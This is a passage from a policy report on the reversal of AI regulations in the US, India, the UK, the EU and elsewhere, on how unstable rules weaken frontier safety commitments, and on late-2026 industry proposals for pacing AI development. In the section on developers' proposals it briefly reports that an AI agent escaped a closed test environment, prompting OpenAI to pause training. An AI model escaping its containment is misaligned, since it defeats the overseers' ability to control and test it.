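Both reversals by a new government came from the same US change of administration in January 2025, so they are closer to one observation than two. The evidence that the election caused the reversal of Order 14110 is strong, because Trump campaigned on revoking it. It is less certain that the election caused the chip rule's reversal. Trump's officials had little attachment to a rule issued in the Biden administration's last week, but a Democratic successor would have faced the same lobbying from Nvidia and complaints from allies.

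*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) examined every American executive order revoked between 1937 and 2013, and linked an order's survival to its own features and to the politics of the day. A later article, *Executive Action That Lasts*, extended the data to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. Presidents had revoked about a quarter of them. A non-ceremonial order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party.

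An order can lose much of its effect without being revoked, so those figures are less reassuring than they may seem. *Between Two Fires*, a paper on what restrains presidents from changing policy, found that half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were later altered. Presidents revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders counted more than once.

The average also includes many routine changes. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* points out that few orders really set policy, and that those few keep changing. For example, Carter, Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each replaced or revised a predecessor's approach to government secrecy. Other revocations are housekeeping, as when Reagan canceled more than 360 obsolete orders at once in 1986, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data.

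An order is harder to reverse if it has already moved people or property. *Executive Action That Lasts* found that presidents revoked 21 percent of orders that directly moved people or property, compared with 30 percent of the rest. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled some military equipment from local police forces. Officials scrapped much of it, and the National Guard blew up one armored vehicle for target practice. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the destroyed equipment could not be returned.

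Most of Order 14110 was more fragile than the AI Safety Institute. Biden told agencies to write reports, guidelines and rules, and the duty on frontier developers had effect only while Commerce kept asking them for information. The institute had staff and signed testing agreements by January 2025. A new president could still have closed it, but he would have been giving up an institute that already worked.

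The political conditions also favored revocation. *Between Two Fires* found that presidents alter fewer orders when they face an opposing Congress or high public disapproval, and in January 2025 Trump's party controlled both houses. He canceled 78 of Biden's orders on his first day, though that count includes memoranda. By comparison, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. The AI order might have been canceled with the rest even if no technology company had complained about it.

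All this research concerns American presidents. It says little about why an Indian ministry would withdraw its own advisory after two weeks.

### Objections from industry

Companies objected in at least five of the ten cases. The best-documented example of their influence is the review order that Trump refused to sign on May 21, 2026. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called Trump as well as David Sacks. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. But he then warned Trump about licensing and argued that a later administration might easily make the testing mandatory.

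But at least two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they supported the testing plan. Some executives, rather than the industry as a whole, therefore delayed the order for 12 days by reaching the president at the right moment. A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation", but this is hard to reconcile with his signing almost the same text on June 2.

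The evidence is somewhat weaker for India and the chip rule. Neither government said that lobbying had changed its mind, but each change matched the complaints closely enough that lobbying probably influenced it.

Other cases show that governments do not always do what technology companies want. Australian ministers abandoned guardrails that the country's main technology trade body had asked for. British ministers dropped a copyright exception that would have helped AI developers, after creators organized against it. Chief executives had asked for delays to both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models, but European legislators postponed only the high-risk rules.

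Pressure for more openness has achieved less. On September 9, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the new rules for reviewing frontier models. The White House had not published them by the next day.

### China and investment

Trump said he canceled the May signing because of the race with China, and the White House had made a similar argument about American leadership when it explained the end of Order 14110. These statements are good evidence that the argument mattered to officials, or at least that they expected voters to accept it, but they are not evidence that a voluntary test would have made the United States lose its lead.

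The same rivalry also led the administration to tighten policy. Lutnick justified the June ban partly by the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that on the day Lutnick lifted the ban, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Fear of China can give officials a reason to remove rules, so that American developers don't fall behind, or to add them, so that China doesn't get hold of American models, and one can't predict the direction of a reversal without knowing which worry is stronger.

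Outside the United States, governments competed mostly for investment. Attracting it was one of the main aims of Australia's plan, and British ministers reportedly feared that regulation would make their country less attractive. The motive is well supported in both countries, but ministers acted without much evidence about whether regulation would keep companies away.

### Pressure from Washington

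American officials have openly urged other governments to regulate AI less. In New Delhi in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, recalled that Vice President JD Vance had tried in Paris to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The New Delhi summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, and MeriTalk noted that this wording fits the Trump administration's position. By June, nearly three dozen countries had signed an American-led declaration committing them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

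The State Department published that list on June 26. On the same day, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and most foreigners still could not use Anthropic's best models.

India dropped its permission clause in March 2024, when Biden was president and his own AI order was in force, so Trump's influence cannot explain the change. Nor can imitation of Biden, since he had never required permission. Nachiappan thought India's approach reflected domestic markets and companies rather than ideas from abroad. Canada's bill died two weeks before Trump's inauguration because of Canadian politics. Canada's AI minister did cite American reluctance to set limits, which may help explain why the government did not revive the bill.

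Britain is the only one of these cases with direct testimony of American influence, from the unnamed Labour sources who said ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with Trump. Timing is the only evidence for a link to Washington in Australia's case, and for the suspicion that Vance's Paris speech led the European Commission to withdraw its liability directive.

### Weak legal basis and poor drafting

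South Africa's case has the clearest cause of the ten, because the minister acted the day after the invented sources became news and gave them as his reason.

Drafting also mattered in India, where Nachiappan thought the advisory's critical problem was the lack of information about its scope and effects. But founders objected to the cost of seeking permission as well as the vague wording, so a clearer advisory might also have failed.

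Law is less useful as a general explanation for the reversals. No court struck down any of the ten measures. Critics had serious arguments against India's permission clause, Biden's use of the Defense Production Act and Lutnick's use of export law, but each government withdrew its measure before a judge ruled on them. The Export Control Reform Act gave the chip rule a firm legal basis but also made it easy to repeal. A weak or flexible legal basis makes a measure easier to reverse, but officials still need a reason to reverse it.

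### The turn toward review in 2026

Eight of the ten results are at least partly looser than the measure the government withdrew. But a list of withdrawn measures will miss most tightening, because canceling a requirement usually leaves fewer requirements, and a government that wants more issues something new. The list therefore doesn't show that AI policy moves only toward deregulation.

In 2026 Trump changed course without canceling any of his own policies, and Order 14179 stayed in force. The White House opened the June order by praising him for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years, then asked developers for early access to their most capable models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the result a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. In November BIS went further with its binding rule on remote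 access to chips.

A sudden jump in capability is the best explanation for the turn toward reviewing models. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, alarmed officials and prompted the White House to back some safety measures. The scope of the June order also supports this explanation, because it covers only the kind of ability that made Mythos alarming. If officials had been responding to general unease about AI, they would probably have included biological weapons, as Biden did, or harm to children.

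Two political factors may have made a review order easier to sign, though only timing connects them to Trump's decision. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. Kahn reported these figures the day after the canceled signing. Sacks had also left his White House post in late March, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos.

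Capability also doesn't explain everything that happened next. Mythos was as dangerous on May 21, when Trump refused to sign, as it was on June 2, when he signed. In tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, yet according to Kahn the government examined plans to widen access to Mythos much more closely than it examined GPT-5.5.

Personal relations seem to have shaped the June ban as well. Schneider (2026) wrote in *Emergency Pod* that a jailbreak and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently triggered it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported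 that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its dealings with the administration had created a lack of trust. Fortune (2026) reported that a co-founder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick in the talks that followed, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. The new cyber abilities explain why officials wanted to see models early, and these quarrels help to explain why one developer received a ban and another a request.

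The turn had limits. When Trump and six companies signed their accord in September, Vance still praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

### Instruments that lasted

Some non-statutory instruments have survived for years, and any explanation of the reversals has to account for them too.

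Trump's Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set principles for federal agencies' own use of AI and required them to publish lists of those uses. Biden revoked many of Trump's orders but kept this one and built on it. It has stayed in force through two changes of party in the White House. In 2022 Congress also made publishing the lists a legal requirement, which removed much of the reason to attack the order.

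NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress told it to write one. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. Trump did not withdraw it, but in his July 2025 action plan he told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Singapore issued its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, revised it in 2020 and added a version for generative AI in 2024. The same party has governed Singapore throughout, so the framework has never gone through a change of governing party like the one that ended US Executive Order 14110.

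Officials have revised or added to all three instruments over time instead of starting again. The instruments either bind only the government or ask companies to act voluntarily, and none can delay a model's release, so opponents had little to gain by canceling them. That probably helped them last, but it also makes them poor evidence of how long a demanding rule would survive.

Modest demands alone did not protect a policy. A few phone calls briefly stopped the May 2026 review order, even though its testing was voluntary. The order had no established users to defend it. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a theoretical paper on presidential power, argues that a president's action can last if it starts a feedback loop that weakens the opposition, and that this depends on the power of interest groups. The AI Safety Institute fits that argument fairly well, since large developers wanted to keep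 it, while few companies had a similar reason to defend the reporting duty.

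## What unstable rules mean for frontier safety commitments

Safety rules can lose part of their effect before anyone cancels them. Developers decide months ahead whether to hire testers, secure their systems and leave time for outside reviews, and they have less reason to do so if they expect a rule to disappear. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this kind of doubt can arise even when a government means well, knows what its policies will do and never changes its goals.

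### The flood plain and the finished model

The two economists called a policy "consistent" if, at every date, the government picks the best option given what people have already done. But people base their decisions on what they expect the government to do later. When the time comes, officials treat those decisions as fixed and overlook that people made them expecting a particular choice from the government.

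One of the paper's examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But once houses are there, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this and build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the plain would prevent both the houses and the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

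The idea helped Kydland and Prescott win a Nobel Prize in 2004, and it also applies to bank regulation and taxes, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*. It fits frontier models fairly well too. Officials can easily threaten to block any model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Once a developer has spent heavily on training such a model and customers are waiting, blocking it becomes harder, and officials may settle for weaker safeguards than they first demanded. A developer that expects this has less reason to build strong safeguards early.

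Companies' own promises have the same weakness. In 2023, Anthropic gave up little by promising to pause training, and it dropped the promise as a pause came to mean giving up more. Its rivals had less reason to pause if they doubted that Anthropic would.

Governments can also break promises to leave companies alone. Trump wrote in his June 2026 order that it did not authorize a licensing system. But as David Sacks had warned, a later president could build one on the same arrangements. A developer that fears this may give officials as little access as it can.

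The theory explains only part of what happened to AI rules. Kydland and Prescott assumed that a government's goals stay the same, but Trump revoked Biden's order because his goals were different. They also noted that a change of administration affects people's expectations immediately. Companies can react earlier, when an election makes a change likely. By the time BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from frontier developers in September 2024, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order behind the proposal.

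### When preparation stops paying

An invented example shows how much the expected life of a rule can matter. A testing program costs a developer 10 units of money to set up. It is worth 6 units a year while the rule requiring it lasts, because the developer avoids fines and keeps government customers. At the end of each year, the government rescinds the rule with probability q.

The developer gets 6 in the first year, an average of 6 × (1 − q) in the second, 6 × (1 − q)² in the third, and so on. These amounts add up to 6/q, so the program is worthwhile only if q is below 0.6.

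| Yearly chance of rescission (q) | Average life of the rule | Expected benefit | Benefit minus setup cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 60 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 12 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 years | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 years | 7.5 | −2.5 |

A rule would have to be very unstable to fail this test. The research on American executive orders found an 11 percent chance of revocation in the next full presidential term, or about 3 percent a year. But an order that one party has promised to cancel is much more likely than average to be revoked.

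Less generous assumptions also lower the limit quickly. If the government might rescind the rule before the first year's benefit arrives, q has to be below 0.375. If the program also costs 20 instead of 10, q has to be below about 0.23. Unstable rules therefore discourage expensive measures the most, such as protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services.

Companies may even delay a program whose expected benefits exceed its costs. Suppose an election in a year will either end the rule or secure it for four more years, and the developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance the rule will end. The program's expected value is 3.2 if the developer starts now and 4.2 if it waits for the result. Waiting gives up 6 in the first year but avoids a 70 percent chance of wasting 10.

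This example leaves out several factors. Testing can still help a developer after a rule ends, by catching faults or reassuring customers, and another jurisdiction may require the same tests. The developer's 6 also excludes the public's benefit from avoiding a disaster. The chance of rescission depends partly on what companies do. If few companies prepare, few will have a reason to defend the rule, and a new government can cancel it more easily.

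Some companies have benefited from waiting to comply with rules that were later reversed. A Colorado business that ignored the 2024 act until May 2026 never had to pay for the impact assessments that legislators then dropped. But nobody appears to have measured how much safety work frontier developers have delayed because they expected rules to change, and the largest developers would probably do much of their testing even without the rules.

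### Lost expertise and improvised orders

Governments also need time to prepare, because testing a frontier model takes specialists and computing power that officials cannot assemble in the week a dangerous model appears. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that Congress will ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected CAISI's capacity and independence. The government has now renamed that body a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

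A shortage of testers would weaken even a binding law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a model, and developers could have released one if the testers missed their deadline. The requirement would have been effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to test every frontier model on time.

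Officials without a settled process are likely to improvise one in a crisis, as they did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association saw a "real need for a formal process", according to a Politico report relayed in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). But companies were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, and one adviser to major developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

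That fear is bad for safety, because voluntary testing works best when developers report faults that officials have not found. Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, went further and told Politico that the government had caused an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". He exaggerated, since the known restrictions covered two developers and both had their models on general sale by July 9.

### The case for flexible instruments

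Amodei wants binding rules, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he explains why they are hard to get right. "Policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly", he writes in a passage that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. By contrast, he notes that four years ago models could hardly program at all, and that they now do most of the programming at the largest AI developers.

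If a legislature had tried to regulate AI at the start of those four years, it would probably have written rules about the wrong dangers. Trump signed an order on cyber-capable models less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, far faster than Congress usually passes a law.

Flexible instruments also make mistakes easier to correct. India's ministry dropped its permission clause after two weeks. If Parliament had enacted the same clause, start-ups might have waited years for a repeal, and some would have closed or moved abroad in the meantime. The EU took more than eight months to postpone its high-risk rules, even though the technical standards companies needed were clearly not ready.

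Bad thresholds are an even greater worry. A computing threshold can miss a dangerous model trained efficiently, and it is harder to correct once it is in a statute, because companies organize their work around it and those that benefit from it will defend it.

These arguments are strong, but they assume that officials will use their freedom to correct errors. Trump ended the reporting duty for frontier models as easily as India's ministry fixed its advisory, and he did not have to show that the duty was a mistake. Officials also don't always act quickly when they can. BIS took 18 months to repeal the chip export rule.

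Legislators can also write a duty into law and let someone else adjust the numbers. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to change the computing threshold for general-purpose models unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. This arrangement is weaker because the legislature still has to adopt the recommendations, but it makes an outdated definition harder to ignore.

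The case for flexibility is most convincing when officials do not yet know what to test for. It also holds in emergencies and for the choice of tests, since developers could learn to pass any tests listed in a statute. It is much weaker for basic duties, such as letting the government examine a model or reporting a serious incident, because these would make as much sense for the next generation of models as for this one.

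### Ways to make a commitment harder to drop

The simplest step is to create a testing body under a department's existing powers, as the Biden administration did with the AI Safety Institute. Such a body can outlast the executive order in force when it was created, but a minister can still cut its staff or change its duties. A statute that names the body and its duties protects it better, provided the legislature also funds it.

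A legislature that is unsure of the science can add a sunset clause, which gives a law an end date. This may win over skeptics, and it forces members to review the rules. It also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing. In autumn 2025, an American law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks because Congress had not renewed it. A clause that requires regular updates but keeps the law's duties in force in the meantime avoids this danger.

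Governments can write testing and security terms into their contracts to buy AI. A court can enforce those terms, and a seller that breaks them may lose revenue. But the terms last only as long as the contract and don't bind developers that don't want government customers. A government can also use its buying power to remove limits, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

Under US consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. A company that tells customers it tests every model for a certain danger, and then skips the tests, may be breaking the law even if no AI statute requires them. Officials already apply consumer-protection law to companies' claims about AI safety, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). State attorneys general have similar powers and are using them without waiting for AI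 laws (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on consumer-protection laws.

How officials use these powers depends on who holds office. Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026) describes an FTC statement that the commission will pursue companies that steer their models' answers without telling users, even if they do so to comply with a state AI law. An agency could therefore use the same power to enforce a safety promise or to act against a safety measure. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that oversees the September accord, so he would have to decide whether to sue companies he is working with.

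Under securities law, investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important to its value. Anthropic is now listed, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced new limits on its own development, including a delay in training its next model. Parekh (2026) reported this from Reuters in *AI*, a technology analyst's newsletter. One morning's trading proves little, but the rise would help investors argue that such promises affect the share price. Their case would be stronger if the promise were specific, because American courts often dismiss claims based on vague statements of good intentions.

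Laws against deception punish companies that don't do what they promise, and a company can comply by promising less. WilmerHale advised clients in November to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". It also told them to confirm that their commitments are consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and with state and local laws. This is good advice for a client, but if every developer follows it, the public will probably see fewer pledges with clear thresholds and dates, as well as fewer empty ones.

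**Duties to publish and follow a framework.** California and the EU partly solve this problem by requiring the largest developers to set out how they manage severe risks, and New York will do the same from January. A developer covered by these laws cannot protect itself by saying nothing, but it can still write a framework that promises little or weaken an existing one. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company with the full duties. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is a much stronger reason to comply.

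### What AI developers proposed in late 2026

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), about the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not yet ask for a slowdown.

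Amodei followed with an essay in September and a more detailed plan on November 30. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day.

| | Employees' letter | Amodei's plan | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | A law with five kinds of duty | Shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |
| What would slow development | Not specified | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a wait before a new model helps build the next | Each limit holds until developers show that their safeguards are good enough |
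| Who would enforce it | Not specified | A government agency | Not specified |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

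The plan goes well beyond any current American law. Parekh explains that developers would have to assess models when training or internal use begins, because thieves can steal unreleased models too. Outside evaluators would work inside companies, much as bank supervisors do. The government could block a release or even a training run, but only by following a defined procedure. Parekh calls this "close to a license to train". Such a procedure would address the main complaint about the June ban, which was that Anthropic received an order with immediate effect and no detailed reasons.

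Anthropic has already adopted some of the plan. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are not enough without a law. Anthropic could end its 14-day wait as easily as it ended its promise to pause, and Amodei himself wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

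OpenAI's proposal is less definite. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to those that did not. Without those details, the limits would be open to the same doubts as the thresholds companies set for themselves after the Seoul summit.

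OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of its intentions than the proposal, because the company gave something up. It also shows why OpenAI wants shared rules, since a cautious developer would lose less if its rivals had to stop too.

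### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large developer can afford but a start-up cannot, and that the plan would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use. In September, he had presented the alarm over AI as a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

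Sacks is right that fixed costs hurt small companies more, and Anthropic would gain if its rivals had to follow rules that it already follows. But Congress could largely avoid burdening small companies by copying California and New York, which apply their full duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Such an exemption could leave out smaller models, though, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially the ones that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

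The industry's views are also less uniform than the word "capture" suggests. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That description fits Washington better than it fits the other large developers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". But a company gives up little by supporting regulation in general, and neither Altman nor Suleyman has endorsed a government power to stop training.

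### The Congress that sits from January 2027

The federal government was slow to respond to these appeals before the election. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence". Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law.

The Democrats who take control of both chambers in January are more interested in regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that members are discussing subjects from copyright to kill switches. In a Quinnipiac poll it cites, 91 percent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. This is weak evidence of support for any particular bill, because "guardrails" could mean anything from a published report to the pause on advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

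Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Democrats had won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate by WilmerHale's count, with 11 races undecided across the two chambers. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if Democrats won all the undecided races, they would need the votes of at least 24 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

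Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as a reason for Democrats to settle for light-touch rules. He writes for the Cato Institute, which would prefer such rules even without the threat of a veto, but his reading of the votes is sound. A law requiring frontier developers to test their models and report incidents seems possible, since Trump has already backed voluntary versions of both. Trump is much less likely to sign a law that lets an agency stop a training run.

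State laws may be the hardest part of any deal. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, while the administration has spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws. A weak federal law that canceled SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

Congress can hold hearings without Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects committees to use subpoenas and ask developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterward. Knowingly giving false information to a congressional investigation can be a crime, so executives who repeat their safety pledges there will take a legal risk they did not take when they signed the pledges.
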